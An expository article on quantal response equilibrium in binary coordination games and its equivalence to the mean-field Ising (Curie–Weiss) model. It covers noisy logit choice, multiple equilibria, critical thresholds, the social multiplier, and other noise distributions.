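# Quantal response equilibrium and the mean-field Ising model: noisy binary choice, multiple equilibria and phase transitions

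## Noisy choice in games and the Ising model of a magnet

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In a QRE, players choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always, and they correctly account for everyone else doing the same. The Ising model, from statistical physics, represents a magnet as many small units that each point up or down and tend to line up with one another, while heat disturbs them. In the mean-field version, every unit responds to the average of all the others. When many people choose between two options, want to match each other, and choose with a particular kind of noise, the two theories lead to the same equation for the average choice.

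A choice between two messaging apps has all these ingredients. An app is worth more to a person the more other people use it, and a person may also like one of the apps for its own sake. We code choosing app A as +1 and app B as −1, so the average choice m runs from −1, with everyone on B, to +1, with everyone on A. The interaction strength J measures how much a person gains from matching the average choice of the others. The bias h is half the private payoff difference, which is how much more A than B would be worth to someone who ignored everyone else. Choosing A gives a payoff of h + Jm, and choosing B gives −(h + Jm).

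### Payoffs, Nash equilibrium and coordination

The smallest version has two people, Ruth and Omar, who only message each other. Let J = 1 and h = 0.2, so that both slightly prefer A. Their payoffs, Ruth's first, are:

| | Omar on A | Omar on B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth on A | 1.2, 1.2 | −0.8, −1.2 |
| Ruth on B | −1.2, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players using A is an equilibrium, and so is both using B. They would both be better off moving from B to A together, but if Ruth switched alone, her payoff would fall from 0.8 to −0.8. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player randomizes, picking A with probability 0.4. Each then expects the same payoff from either app, so neither can gain by changing.

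*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) defines a coordination game as one with several Nash equilibria, in which the players face the problem of settling on a good one. This problem remains in large groups. *Ising Game on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2021) considers a population in which everyone influences everyone else equally and nobody has a bias. Without noise, the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomizes, one where everyone chooses +1 and one where everyone chooses −1.

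The app game is also a potential game, which means that one function of all the choices, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. For Ruth and Omar the potential is 1.4 when both use A, 0.6 when both use B and −1 when they differ. If Omar is on A and Ruth joins him, her payoff rises from −1.2 to 1.2, a gain of 2.4, and the potential rises from −1 to 1.4, also by 2.4. (The potential is not the sum of the payoffs, which would rise by 4.4.) Leonidov and colleagues note that binary games of this form have a potential whenever influence is symmetric, meaning that Ruth's choice matters to Omar as much as his matters to her. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, because no player can gain by switching alone from the combination of choices with the highest potential.

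### Why choice is noisy

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who gets more from A than from B always picks A, however small the difference. People choose less consistently when the options are close, and psychologists measured this long before game theorists studied it. They asked subjects which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Subjects seldom erred when one signal was much stronger, but their answers approached random guessing as the difference shrank to zero.

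A simple model of this adds a random shock to the value of each option and lets the person take the option with the larger total. The distribution of the shocks determines the choice probabilities. If the shocks are independent draws from what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, the result is logit choice:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

Here x is the expected payoff of A minus that of B. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A, the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), equal βx. The precision β, usually written λ in papers on QRE, sets how sharply choice responds to payoffs, and its inverse T = 1/β is the noise level. With a payoff difference of 1, a person chooses the better app 55% of the time if β = 0.2 and 88% of the time if β = 2. The rule never gives an option zero probability, and larger payoff losses make errors less likely. Adding the same amount to both payoffs does not change the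 choice probabilities.

*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes two interpretations of the shocks. They may be mistakes, in which case Ruth misjudges what the apps are worth to her and might choose differently tomorrow in identical circumstances. Or they may be unobserved tastes, in which case Ruth knows which app she wants, perhaps because her sister designed its icons, and her choice looks random only to people who cannot see her reasons. Economists more often take this second view. Under it, QRE departs less from rationality than it first appears to, since every player does the best they can with private information. The formula is the same under both interpretations, so data on how many people chose each app at one moment cannot distinguish them, though watching the same people choose repeatedly might.

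Both interpretations differ from a mixed strategy. In the mixed equilibrium above, Ruth randomizes because she is indifferent, but under logit choice she can strictly prefer A on average and still sometimes choose B. Game theorists had also studied "trembles", small errors that they let shrink to zero to rule out fragile Nash equilibria. In QRE the errors remain, and their probability depends on how much payoff a player would lose by making them.

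### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought noisy choice into games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They assumed that players respond to expected payoffs with noise and expect other players to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of choice probabilities such that, if all players expect these probabilities and respond with noise, their choices have the same probabilities. A QRE is therefore a fixed point, and McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists.

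If Ruth and Omar each think the other will pick A with probability p, the expected payoff difference in favour of A is 4p − 1.6. With β = 2 and a starting belief of p = 0.5, the difference is 0.4 and logit choice gives A a probability of 0.69. This response differs from the belief, so 0.5 is not a QRE. A belief of 0.69 produces a response of 0.91, a belief of 0.91 produces 0.98, and the sequence settles at 0.991, where belief and response agree. Starting from 0.2, the same steps lead down to 0.063. A third QRE is at 0.285, but any small departure from it grows.

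Goeree and colleagues find the same pattern in a game between two workers whose joint result depends on the smaller of their two efforts. The game has one QRE in which high effort is almost certain, one in which low effort is almost certain, and an unstable one in between. They add that with enough noise the high-effort equilibrium can vanish. The app game behaves similarly, with a single QRE at β = 0.5 in which each person chooses A about 60% of the time.

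At β = 0 payoffs have no influence, so each app gets half of the choices. As β → ∞, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that logit QRE then approach Nash equilibria, though some of the game's Nash equilibria may not be limits of logit QRE.

A serious objection to QRE as a theory of behaviour is that, with suitably chosen shocks, it can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, the kind that a payoff table describes. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved this in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. For example, suppose that one option has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 2. If the worse option receives a shock of +2 with probability p, and otherwise a negative shock that makes the average shock zero, it is chosen with probability p, which can be as close to 1 as one likes.

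Goeree and colleagues accept the mathematics but reply that nearly all applications assume shocks that are independent and have the same distribution for every option, and that this assumption rules out some behavior. For Ruth and Omar, it excludes every equilibrium in which both choose A with the same probability between 0.4 and 0.5, because A is the better reply in that range and each of them would have to choose it more than half the time. Logit choice satisfies the assumption. How much the assumption excludes depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff, it excludes only cooperation rates of one half or more.

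### Spins, temperature and the Gibbs distribution

An external magnetic field magnetizes iron, and at low temperatures the iron stays magnetized after the field is removed. As the iron slowly warms, its magnetization shrinks and vanishes sharply at a critical temperature. In his doctoral thesis in Hamburg, Ernst Ising studied whether statistical mechanics could explain this (Külske, 2025, *The Ising model*). His supervisor, Wilhelm Lenz, had proposed the Ising model in 1920.

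The model keeps very little of a real magnet. Each site i of a lattice carries a spin sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. A coupling Jᵢⱼ connects each pair of neighbouring spins, and an external field h pushes all spins in one direction. Mullick and Sen (2025), in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*, write the energy of a configuration, a complete list of which spins are up and which are down, as

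E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − h Σ sᵢ

where the first sum counts each pair once. With positive couplings, a pair that agrees has lower energy than a pair that disagrees. The letter J without subscripts will stand for the sum of one spin's couplings to all the others.

Physicists assign a probability to each configuration of spins rather than following each spin through time. In equilibrium, this probability is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the configuration's energy and T is the temperature in units of energy. This is the Gibbs distribution. Two spins with a coupling of 1 and no field agree with probability 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.60 at T = 5. At very high temperatures, all configurations become equally likely, while near zero only those with the lowest energy have appreciable probability. The same definition applies to any potential game, with the potential in place of −E, so each configuration has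 a probability proportional to exp(β × potential).

### Phase transitions

The average spin m is the magnetization. It is the magnet's order parameter, a quantity that is zero in a material's disordered phase and nonzero in its ordered phase. *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions* credits the general concept to the Soviet physicist Lev Landau.

A phase transition is a sudden change in a system's behaviour at a particular value of the temperature, the field or some other condition. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes two kinds. In a first-order transition, a basic quantity such as the magnetization m jumps. This happens in a cold magnet when the field passes through zero and m changes sign. In a continuous transition, m grows from zero without a jump, as it does when a magnet without a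 field cools through its critical temperature.

Strictly speaking, only an infinite system can do either, because the Gibbs probabilities of a finite system come from a finite sum of exponentials, which varies smoothly with temperature and field. As the number of spins grows, the change in m around zero field becomes steeper, until in a very large magnet it can't be distinguished from a jump. Physicists took a while to agree on this. At a meeting in 1937, the audience was so divided over whether the theory could produce a sharp transition that the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

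Ising found no phase transition in a one-dimensional chain and wrongly guessed that higher dimensions would not have one either. Rudolf Peierls proved in 1936 that a two-dimensional lattice is ordered at low temperatures, and Lars Onsager exactly solved the two-dimensional model without a field in 1944. In a chain, heat always breaks the alignment somewhere, and a single break separates all the spins on its left from those on its right. In a plane, many other routes around the break still connect distant spins. According to *Origins of the Ising model* (2025), physicists had by 1944 also come to regard the model as one of cooperative phenomena in general, once they recognized that models of ordering in alloys were equivalent to it.

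### Weiss's mean field

An older and much easier method gives an approximate answer. In *L'hypothèse du champ moléculaire et la propriété ferromagnétique*, Weiss (1907) started from Paul Langevin's theory of weakly magnetic materials, in which an outside field aligns the molecules while thermal agitation keeps disordering them. Weiss added a second field, produced by the molecules themselves.

In terms of the Ising model, which came later, Weiss's method starts with a single spin. Its neighbours push it up or down, and the push varies as they fluctuate. Weiss replaced each neighbour by its average, m, which physicists call the mean-field approximation. The spin then faces a constant field h + Jm, so its average is easy to calculate. Since this spin is no different from the rest, its average must also be m. This gives the Curie–Weiss equation, which has m on both sides and also arises from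 logit choice.

The mean-field approximation overestimates order, because a steady push aligns spins more effectively than a fluctuating push of the same average strength. On a square lattice, where each spin has four neighbours, the approximation gives a critical temperature of 4 times the coupling between two neighbours, while Onsager's exact solution gives about 2.27 times. For a one-dimensional chain, it predicts an ordered phase that does not exist. Kadanoff also considers it a grave failure that the approximation predicts a phase transition even in a small system.

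The approximation works best where each spin has many neighbours. In the extreme case, the complete graph, all N spins interact equally, and each pair has a coupling of J/N so that each spin's total coupling stays near J as N grows. No single spin matters much, and the error of the approximation disappears as N goes to infinity. App users who care about an app's share of all users are in this position, while those who care only about which app their five closest friends use are closer to spins on a lattice.

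## How logit choice leads to the Curie–Weiss equation

Weiss reached his equation by replacing a spin's fluctuating neighbours with their average. Two economists, William Brock and Steven Durlauf, reached the same equation from individual decisions. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, studied people who want to conform but decide separately, each taking the behaviour of the others as given. In their model, the payoff of option s, which is +1 or −1, has three parts:

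U(s) = hs + Jsmᵉ + ε(s)

The first part is the private payoff, and its form fits any pair of private values because there are only two options. If app A is worth 7 to someone and app B is worth 3, then h = 2, and the remaining 5 is common to both apps, so it doesn't affect the choice. The second part is the gain from matching, where mᵉ is the average choice the person expects from the others. The third part is the random shock that produces logit choice. People know only their own shocks.

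### The derivation

A person chooses A when U(+1) is larger than U(−1). The first two parts of the payoff change sign between the options, so the difference between them is twice their size, and the condition for choosing A is

ε(−1) − ε(+1) < 2(h + Jmᵉ)

Call the right-hand side z. The extreme-value distribution gives a shock a probability of exp(−e^(−βx)) of falling below x. Suppose that A's shock is ε, and write u for e^(−βε), which has the probability density e^(−u). A wins if B's shock is below ε + z, which has probability exp(−ue^(−βz)). Averaging over all values of u gives

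P(+1) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−u) exp(−ue^(−βz)) du = 1 / (1 + e^(−βz)) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2β(h + Jmᵉ)])

This is the logit rule. The average of a variable that takes the values +1 and −1 is P(+1) − P(−1), so

m = (1 − exp[−2β(h + Jmᵉ)]) / (1 + exp[−2β(h + Jmᵉ)]) = tanh[β(h + Jmᵉ)]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. The 2 in the exponent is part of its definition, tanh x = (e²ˣ − 1)/(e²ˣ + 1).

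So far, people may expect anything at all. Leonidov (2024), in *Likelihood Equilibria in the Ising Game*, keeps this stage separate from the next. For any given mᵉ, right or wrong, he shows that tanh[β(h + Jmᵉ)] is both the mean of the average choice and its most probable value in a large population. The last step is to require that people expect correctly, so that mᵉ = m:

m = tanh[β(h + Jm)]

This is the Curie–Weiss equation. The requirement of correct expectations is a strong assumption about people, and nothing in the logit rule implies it.

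### Solving one case

The equation usually cannot be solved with a simple formula, but repeated substitution works well. Suppose people choose between two apps with no bias, so h = 0, and let βJ = 1.5. If everyone expects an average of 0.1, meaning that 55% of people will choose A, the resulting average is tanh(0.15) = 0.149, so the expectation was too low. Substituting 0.149 gives 0.220, then 0.318, 0.444, 0.582, 0.703, 0.784, 0.826 and 0.845. The sequence converges to about 0.859, where 93% of people choose A and everyone expects 93% to do so.

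Starting from −0.1 leads to −0.859 in the same way. An expected average of exactly zero also produces an average of zero, so the equation has three solutions. Near zero, tanh x is almost equal to x, so each step multiplies a small average by about βJ. The sequence therefore moved away from zero here, but it would have shrunk back if βJ had been below 1.

The substitution is a calculation method. It describes a real population only if everyone revises their expectations at the same time, always to the last average they saw.

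Leonidov argues that small differences in people's expectations have little effect in a large population. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel, but not completely, because tanh is curved. In the example, if expectations are scattered around the correct value of 0.859 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average choice is about 0.84.

### What Brock and Durlauf proved

Brock and Durlauf showed that at least one equilibrium always exists. When everyone has the same average choice, this follows from the continuity of the right-hand side of the equation. It is above −1 at m = −1 and below +1 at m = +1, so it must equal m somewhere in between.

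Identical people who want to match also cannot behave differently on average. Suppose Ruth chose A more often than Omar did. The others Omar faces include Ruth but not himself, so their average would be higher than the average Ruth faces. Omar would then have the stronger reason to choose A and would choose it more often than Ruth, which contradicts the assumption.

The law of large numbers connects the average people expect with the one that occurs. Once expectations are fixed, each person's choice depends only on their own shocks, so the choices are independent, and the average of many independent choices is close to its mean. For N people, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 − m²)/N). In the example with m = 0.859, this is about 0.05 for a hundred people and 0.0005 for a million. A person who expects an average of 0.859 in a large population will therefore see one very close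 to it.

They also considered a different motive for conforming. Instead of gaining Jsmᵉ from matching, people might suffer a penalty that grows with the square of their distance from the average, −(J/2)(s − mᵉ)². Because s² is always 1, expanding the square gives

−(J/2)(s − mᵉ)² = Jsmᵉ − (J/2)(1 + (mᵉ)²)

The first term on the right is the original gain from matching. The second is the same whether the person chooses A or B, so it cannot affect the choice. The two motives therefore give identical choice probabilities and equilibria, and no one could distinguish them using data on choices alone.

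The gain and penalty versions do differ in how well off people are. With βJ = 1.5 and no bias, moving from the equilibrium at zero to the one at 0.859 raises a person's expected payoff by about 0.45J if matching brings a gain, but by only about 0.08J if deviating brings a penalty. Under the penalty, the few who choose B when most choose A lose a great deal, which offsets most of the majority's gain.

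### The equilibria are quantal response equilibria

Brock and Durlauf's conditions closely resemble those that McKelvey and Palfrey set for a QRE, but the two literatures developed mostly separately. Some papers on social interactions mentioned that QRE was relevant but did not work out the connection.

*Quantal Response Equilibria in Binary Choice Games on Graphs* (Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov, 2019) starts with a more general game, in which any player may influence any other by any amount and the shocks need not have an extreme-value distribution. Each player has an expectation about every player who influences them. QRE requires these expectations to be correct, which gives one equation per player. When all players influence each other equally, these equations reduce to the single equation that Brock and Durlauf had derived. With extreme-value shocks, it becomes the Curie–Weiss equation.

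Results about QRE therefore apply to the conformity model, including McKelvey and Palfrey's on existence and on the limit of vanishing noise.

The derivation also uses the average without approximation, unlike Weiss's method. Ruth cannot see what Omar will choose, so she must decide based on what she expects. Since her payoff is linear in his choice, her expected payoff depends only on his average choice.

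So the equation is exact even for two people, provided that J multiplies the average of the other players' choices, excluding one's own. Ruth and Omar's three equilibria at β = 2 have expected averages of 0.98, −0.43 and −0.87, which all satisfy m = tanh[2(0.2 + m)]. Kadanoff's complaint that mean-field theory predicts a transition even in a small system does not apply to the game, because a small game can have several equilibria. A large population is needed only to make the actual average close to the expected one. With two people, the actual average can only be −1, 0 or +1.

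This exactness depends on the payoff being linear in what others do. If an app became useful only once half of a person's friends had joined, she could not calculate her expected payoff from the expected average alone. She would need to know the probability of each possible number of friends joining.

### A dictionary

*Ising model versus normal form game* (Galam and Walliser, 2009) matches a spin with a player, its state with the player's action, and the negative of its energy with the player's payoff. The following table extends these matches to the quantities in the Curie–Weiss equation.

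| Symbol | In the game | In the magnet |
|---|---|---|
| s | A person's choice, +1 or −1 | A spin, up or down |
| h | Bias, half the private payoff difference | External field |
| J | Interaction strength, the desire to conform | Total coupling of one spin to the others |
| T | Noise level | Temperature |
| β = 1/T | Precision | Inverse temperature |
| m | Average choice | Magnetization |
| s(h + Jm) | Expected payoff before the shock | Energy of a spin in the mean field, with the sign reversed |

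The entries correspond because they appear in the same places in the equation. Leonidov and colleagues find the agreement rather surprising, since a game's equilibrium comes from mutually consistent individual choices, while a magnet's comes from minimizing free energy.

### Converting payoffs, and the factors of 2

Experiments usually give subjects a payoff table, not values of h and J. Let a be the payoff from choosing A when the other player chooses A, b from choosing A when the other chooses B, c from choosing B when the other chooses A, and d from choosing B when the other chooses B. If the other player chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff difference in favour of A, as Goeree and colleagues write it, is

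Δ(p) = p(a − c + d − b) + b − d

Substituting p = (1 + m)/2 and setting the result equal to 2(h + Jm) gives

h = (a + b − c − d)/4 and J = (a − b − c + d)/4

Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone (2024), in *Asymmetric games on networks*, obtain the same divisor of 4 for each pair of players. In their model, each person plays every neighbour and adds up the payoffs, so the bias and the total influence on a person both grow with the number of neighbours. They compensate by dividing the precision by the average number of neighbours. This correction is unnecessary if the payoff is averaged over opponents instead.

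In the simplest coordination game, two players get 1 each if they match and 0 if they do not. Here a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, so h = 0 and J = ½. J is half the gain from matching because the payoff difference between choosing +1 and −1 is 2Jm, which equals 2J when the other player chooses +1 and m = 1.

With β = 1.5, someone who mistakenly took J to be 1 would get βJ = 1.5 and expect 93% of people to choose the same option. The correct value is βJ = 0.75, for which the only equilibrium is an even split. A 93% majority would require β = 3.

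Galam and Walliser contains such a slip. The derivation leads to a divisor of 4, but the printed final formulas are J = (a − b − c + d)/2 and h = a + b − c − d. For Ruth and Omar's table, these give J = 2 and h = 0.8 instead of 1 and 0.2.

Other differences are matters of convention:

- Hiura, Koike and Kanazawa (2026), in *Detailed balance and phase transition in Nash equilibria of mean-field Ising game*, who study forward-looking players, write the gain from matching as (J/2)m, so their J is twice the J used here.
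- Some authors write the energy of a magnet as a sum over all i and j, which counts each pair of spins twice and needs a factor of ½ in front.
- Economists often code choices as 1 and 0 and use the share p who choose A instead of m. The log-odds of choosing A are then 2β(h − J) + 4βJp. A regression of the log-odds on the expected share therefore estimates 4βJ, and the value βJ = 1.5 from the example would appear as a coefficient of 6.

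The conversion also discards some information. Any symmetric two-by-two game, including a prisoner's dilemma, has an h and a J. In one that Goeree and colleagues discuss, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and the other player gets 0. With cooperation as +1, the formulas give h = −2.25 and J = −0.25, which mean a strong bias towards defection and a slight gain from doing the opposite of the other player. These two numbers determine how often people cooperate at any noise level, but we cannot tell from them that both players would be better off if both cooperated. That depends on how much a player benefits from the other's cooperation, whatever the player does. In this game, that benefit adds a further payoff term of 3.75 times the other player's choice.

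Galam and Walliser found that the two-spin Ising model could reproduce every pattern of Nash equilibria in two-by-two games. But the model needed such a term to represent the dilemma, and they knew of no physical meaning for it. Like the extra term in Brock and Durlauf's quadratic penalty, this term affects how well off people are but not what they choose. Several games can therefore correspond to the same Ising model, as *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) also points out.

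## The critical noise level and the average choice near it

With no bias, the Curie–Weiss equation becomes m = tanh(βJm). Its solutions depend only on βJ, the interaction strength divided by the noise level. An even split, m = 0, is always a solution. The slope of tanh(βJm) at m = 0 determines whether there are others.

The curve tanh(βJm) has slope βJ at zero and, for positive m, bends downward as it flattens towards 1. If βJ is 1 or less, the curve starts no steeper than the line y = m and then falls below it, so there is no positive solution. If βJ is greater than 1, the curve starts steeper than the line and rises above it. It is below the line again at m = 1, because tanh never reaches 1, so it crosses the line once in between. The negative side is a mirror image, and m = 0 is always a solution. The number of equilibria therefore goes from one to three as βJ rises above 1, which makes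 T = J the critical noise level.

In the two-app example, βJ is the number of percentage points by which a person's probability of choosing A rises when the expected share of A rises from 50% to 51%. Below the critical noise level, βJ is greater than 1, so a small expected majority produces a larger one, as in the earlier substitution. The even split is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. A lopsided outcome is an example of symmetry breaking, because nothing in the model favours either app.

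At the threshold, βJ = 1, a person who expects everyone else to choose A chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. If people would follow even a unanimous crowd less often than that, an unbiased population has no lopsided equilibrium.

Blume, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, explain the threshold by the number of people open to influence. Large shocks determine most people's choices whatever others do, and the rest are too few to sustain a majority by following one another. A strong bias has a similar effect, so when h ≠ 0, βJ > 1 is necessary for three equilibria but no longer sufficient.

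### How the majority grows

The positive solution grows quickly once βJ passes 1. The last column of this table gives an approximation that holds near the threshold.

| βJ | Positive solution m | Share choosing the majority option | √(3(βJ − 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none (m = 0) | 50% | – |
| 1.01 | 0.172 | 59% | 0.173 |
| 1.1 | 0.503 | 75% | 0.548 |
| 1.2 | 0.659 | 83% | 0.775 |
| 1.5 | 0.859 | 93% | 1.225 |
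| 2 | 0.958 | 98% | 1.732 |

When noise is only 1% below the critical level, choices split 59% to 41%, and when it is 9% below, they split 75% to 25%.

To see where the approximation comes from, apply the inverse of tanh to both sides of the full equation, including the bias. The inverse has the series m + m³/3 + m⁵/5 + …, so

βh = (1 − βJ)m + m³/3 + m⁵/5 + …

Near the critical point m is small, and the first two terms on the right are usually enough. They give three results:

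- With no bias and βJ slightly above 1, the two terms must cancel, so m² ≈ 3(βJ − 1). The average choice grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold.
- With βJ below 1 and a very small bias, the cubic term is negligible and m ≈ βh/(1 − βJ). The response to a unit of bias is β/(1 − βJ), which physicists call the susceptibility. It can also be written 1/(T − J), and it grows without limit as T falls to J.
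- At βJ = 1 the linear term disappears, leaving m ≈ (3βh)^(1/3).

At the critical point, the average choice grows as the cube root of the bias, so the population is extremely sensitive to small biases. Let J = T = 1 and h = 0.001, so that A is worth 0.002 more than B. Without interaction, 50.05% of people would choose A, but with it about 57% do. This sensitivity falls quickly as the bias grows, since a bias eight times as large only doubles the average choice.

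As noise rises toward the threshold, the response of a lopsided equilibrium to extra bias also becomes very large, but it is about half the response at the same distance above the threshold.

The powers in these formulas, 1/2, −1 and 1/3, are called critical exponents (the third is often given as its reciprocal, 3). These are the mean-field values. On a square lattice, the magnetization instead grows as the 1/8 power of the distance from the critical temperature.

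### The social multiplier

Economists derived the factor 1/(1 − βJ) in a different way. Suppose someone offers everyone a small reward for choosing A. The reward changes some choices directly. Those changes raise the expected share of A, which leads more people to choose A, and so on. The ratio of the total effect to the direct effect is the social multiplier.

Take a city of a million people, evenly divided between the apps, with J = 1 and β = 0.8. A reward of 0.02 raises h by 0.01. If everyone still expected an even split, m would rise by βh = 0.008, which means that 4,000 people would move to A. A higher expected average then adds 0.8 times as many, or 3,200, followed by 2,560 and so on. The sum is

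4,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 4,000 / (1 − 0.8) = 20,000

So the multiplier is 5, and the share of A rises from 50% to 52%. The susceptibility is β times the multiplier, because the response would be β if nobody cared about matching. The rounds are a way of adding up the effect, since in an equilibrium with correct expectations people expect the whole increase from the start.

A trial that gave the reward to a few hundred people scattered around the city would miss most of the effect of giving it to everyone. The reward would raise their probability of choosing A by 0.4 percentage points, whereas the share of people choosing A rises by 2 points when everyone gets it.

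In general, the multiplier equals 1/(1 − βJ(1 − m²)), so it depends on the average choice m and is largest when opinion is evenly divided. If 80% of the people in this city already used A because of some larger bias, the multiplier would be about 2, since fewer people would be close to indifferent. It also falls again as noise drops below the critical level. At βJ = 1.5, it is only about 1.65 in the equilibrium where 93% choose the same app.

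The multiplier can become infinite only because choices are discrete. Blume and colleagues also analyse a model in which people choose an amount, such as hours of study, and incur a quadratic penalty for differing from the group's average. If φ is the strength of the penalty, each person's best amount is φ/(1 + φ) times the expected average plus 1/(1 + φ) times their private incentive. Because the weight on the average is always less than 1, the equilibrium is unique. The multiplier is 1 + φ, which is always finite. Stronger conformity in this model makes people respond less to their own incentives, and the multiplier only makes up for that loss. In the binary model, conformity leaves the direct response at an even split unchanged, so the multiplier increases the total response.

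The critical point is attractive as an explanation of economic turbulence because small causes have large effects near it. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, considers a quantity that returns to equilibrium at a rate κ after random shocks. Its variance and recovery time are both proportional to 1/κ. If κ is proportional to 1 − βJ, as it is for simple adjustment towards the logit response, then moving from βJ = 0.8 to 0.98 makes the variance ten times as large. This could help explain why economies and markets fluctuate more than the news seems to justify. But it requires them to be near a critical point, and Bouchaud acknowledges that no decisive evidence yet supports the models he reviews.

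### Other kinds of noise

Logit choice is convenient, but nothing guarantees that people's shocks have an extreme-value distribution. For other distributions, Leonidov and colleagues write the equilibrium condition as

m = 2F(2h + 2Jm) − 1

where F(z) is the probability that the shock to B minus the shock to A is less than z. Call the density of this difference Φ. At h = 0 and m = 0, the slope of the right-hand side is 4JΦ(0), so the even split becomes unstable when

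4JΦ(0) = 1

Φ(0) measures how many people are nearly indifferent between the two apps when both are equally popular. These are the people a small majority can sway.

With logit choice, Φ(0) = β/4, and the condition becomes βJ = 1 again. If each shock is instead Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/β, the difference between the two shocks has a standard deviation of √2/β and Φ(0) = β/(2√π). The threshold is then βJ = √π/2, or about 0.886. For shocks with a Cauchy distribution of scale 1/β, which has much heavier tails, the threshold is βJ = π/2, or about 1.571.

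These numbers are not directly comparable, because β scales each distribution differently. An extreme-value shock with precision β has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, not 1/β. When the difference between the two shocks has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the critical interaction strength is 0.551 for logit choice and 0.627 for Gaussian noise. Logit noise therefore permits multiple equilibria at a weaker interaction than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, although comparing 1 with 0.886 suggests the opposite.

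The effect of heavy tails on multiple equilibria depends on whether the variance is held fixed. Blume and colleagues write that fatter tails work against multiple equilibria, but they are describing what happens when β falls and the whole distribution spreads out. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) compares distributions with the same variance and concludes that heavy tails generally make multiple equilibria easier to obtain. A distribution with more extreme values must also have more values near the centre to keep its variance the same, and this usually gives it a higher peak. Both results follow from the height of the density.

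Gordon and colleagues interpret the random term as a lasting difference in taste, but the condition for equilibrium has the same form. They prove that, for any single-peaked density, some bias allows multiple equilibria once the interaction exceeds a threshold set by the height of the peak. When the two shocks are independent and have the same distribution, Φ is symmetric and highest at zero, so this is also the threshold for an unbiased population.

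For any smooth noise density with a single, rounded peak, the lopsided equilibria separate from the even split as the square root of the distance from the threshold, and the range of biases that allow several equilibria widens as the 3/2 power of that distance. The coefficients depend on the distribution. If K is the ratio of J to its critical value, logit choice gives m² ≈ 3(K − 1), while Gaussian noise gives m² ≈ 3.82(K − 1). With an interaction 1% above critical, the average choice is about 0.17 for logit and 0.19 for Gaussian noise.

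The conditions on the density matter, as two examples show. In the first, each shock is uniformly distributed over an interval, so the density of the difference is a triangle with a sharp corner at its peak. Solving the equation gives m = 4(K − 1)/K² for K between 1 and 2. Near the threshold, the average therefore grows in proportion to the distance from it rather than to the square root of that distance. At 1% above critical, the average is only 0.04.

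For the second example, let each shock be close to +1 or −1 with equal probability, with a little smooth noise added. The density of the difference between two shocks then has three peaks, near −2, 0 and 2. At J = 1.5, an unbiased population can settle at 75% on A. The payoff difference is then 1.5, which is too small to change the choice of the quarter of people whose shocks favour B by about 2. But if everyone expects almost everyone to choose A, the payoff difference is about 3, and almost everyone does. B has two corresponding equilibria, so there are four stable outcomes instead of two. A threshold therefore exists more generally than the familiar split of one equilibrium into three.

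Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, used the common exponents to look for imitation without knowing the distribution of tastes. They considered an outside influence, such as a falling price, that slowly moves people from one option to the other. Its effect is greatest near the middle of the change, where the multiplier is largest. If ε is the distance below the threshold, the peak rate of change is proportional to 1/ε. In the expansion above, the linear term εm dominates until m is about √ε, which corresponds to a bias of order ε^(3/2), so the width of the peak is also of order ε^(3/2). The peak's height is therefore proportional to its width to the power −2/3.

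Without imitation, if populations differ only in how varied their tastes are, the height of the peak is proportional to 1/width. Halving the width would then double the height, whereas near the critical point it raises the height by only about 59%. The test assumes that the influence changes at the same steady rate in every population. If it changes twice as fast in one country as in another, the peak there will be twice as high and half as wide, with or without imitation.

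### Three or more options

The smooth growth of a majority from zero depends on there being only two options. Suppose that people choose among three apps that are equally good, and that the payoff from app k is J times its expected share pₖ. Logit choice and correct expectations give

pₖ = exp(βJpₖ) / [exp(βJp₁) + exp(βJp₂) + exp(βJp₃)]

With two apps, the payoff difference in this version is J(p₁ − p₂) = Jm, half of the earlier 2Jm, so the same threshold is now at βJ = 2 instead of 1.

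An even split among q apps is always an equilibrium. If people expect one app's share to be slightly above 1/q, its actual share exceeds 1/q by βJ/q times as much. The even split is therefore stable until βJ = q, which is 3 for three apps. Lopsided equilibria, however, appear earlier. If one app has share x and the others divide the rest equally, the equation becomes

βJ = [2/(3x − 1)] ln[2x/(1 − x)]

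As x rises from 1/3 to 1, the right-hand side falls from 3 to a minimum of about 2.746 at x ≈ 0.585, then rises without limit. There is no lopsided equilibrium when βJ is below this minimum. When βJ reaches it, a lopsided equilibrium appears in which the leading app already has about 58.5% of users and the other two have about 21% each.

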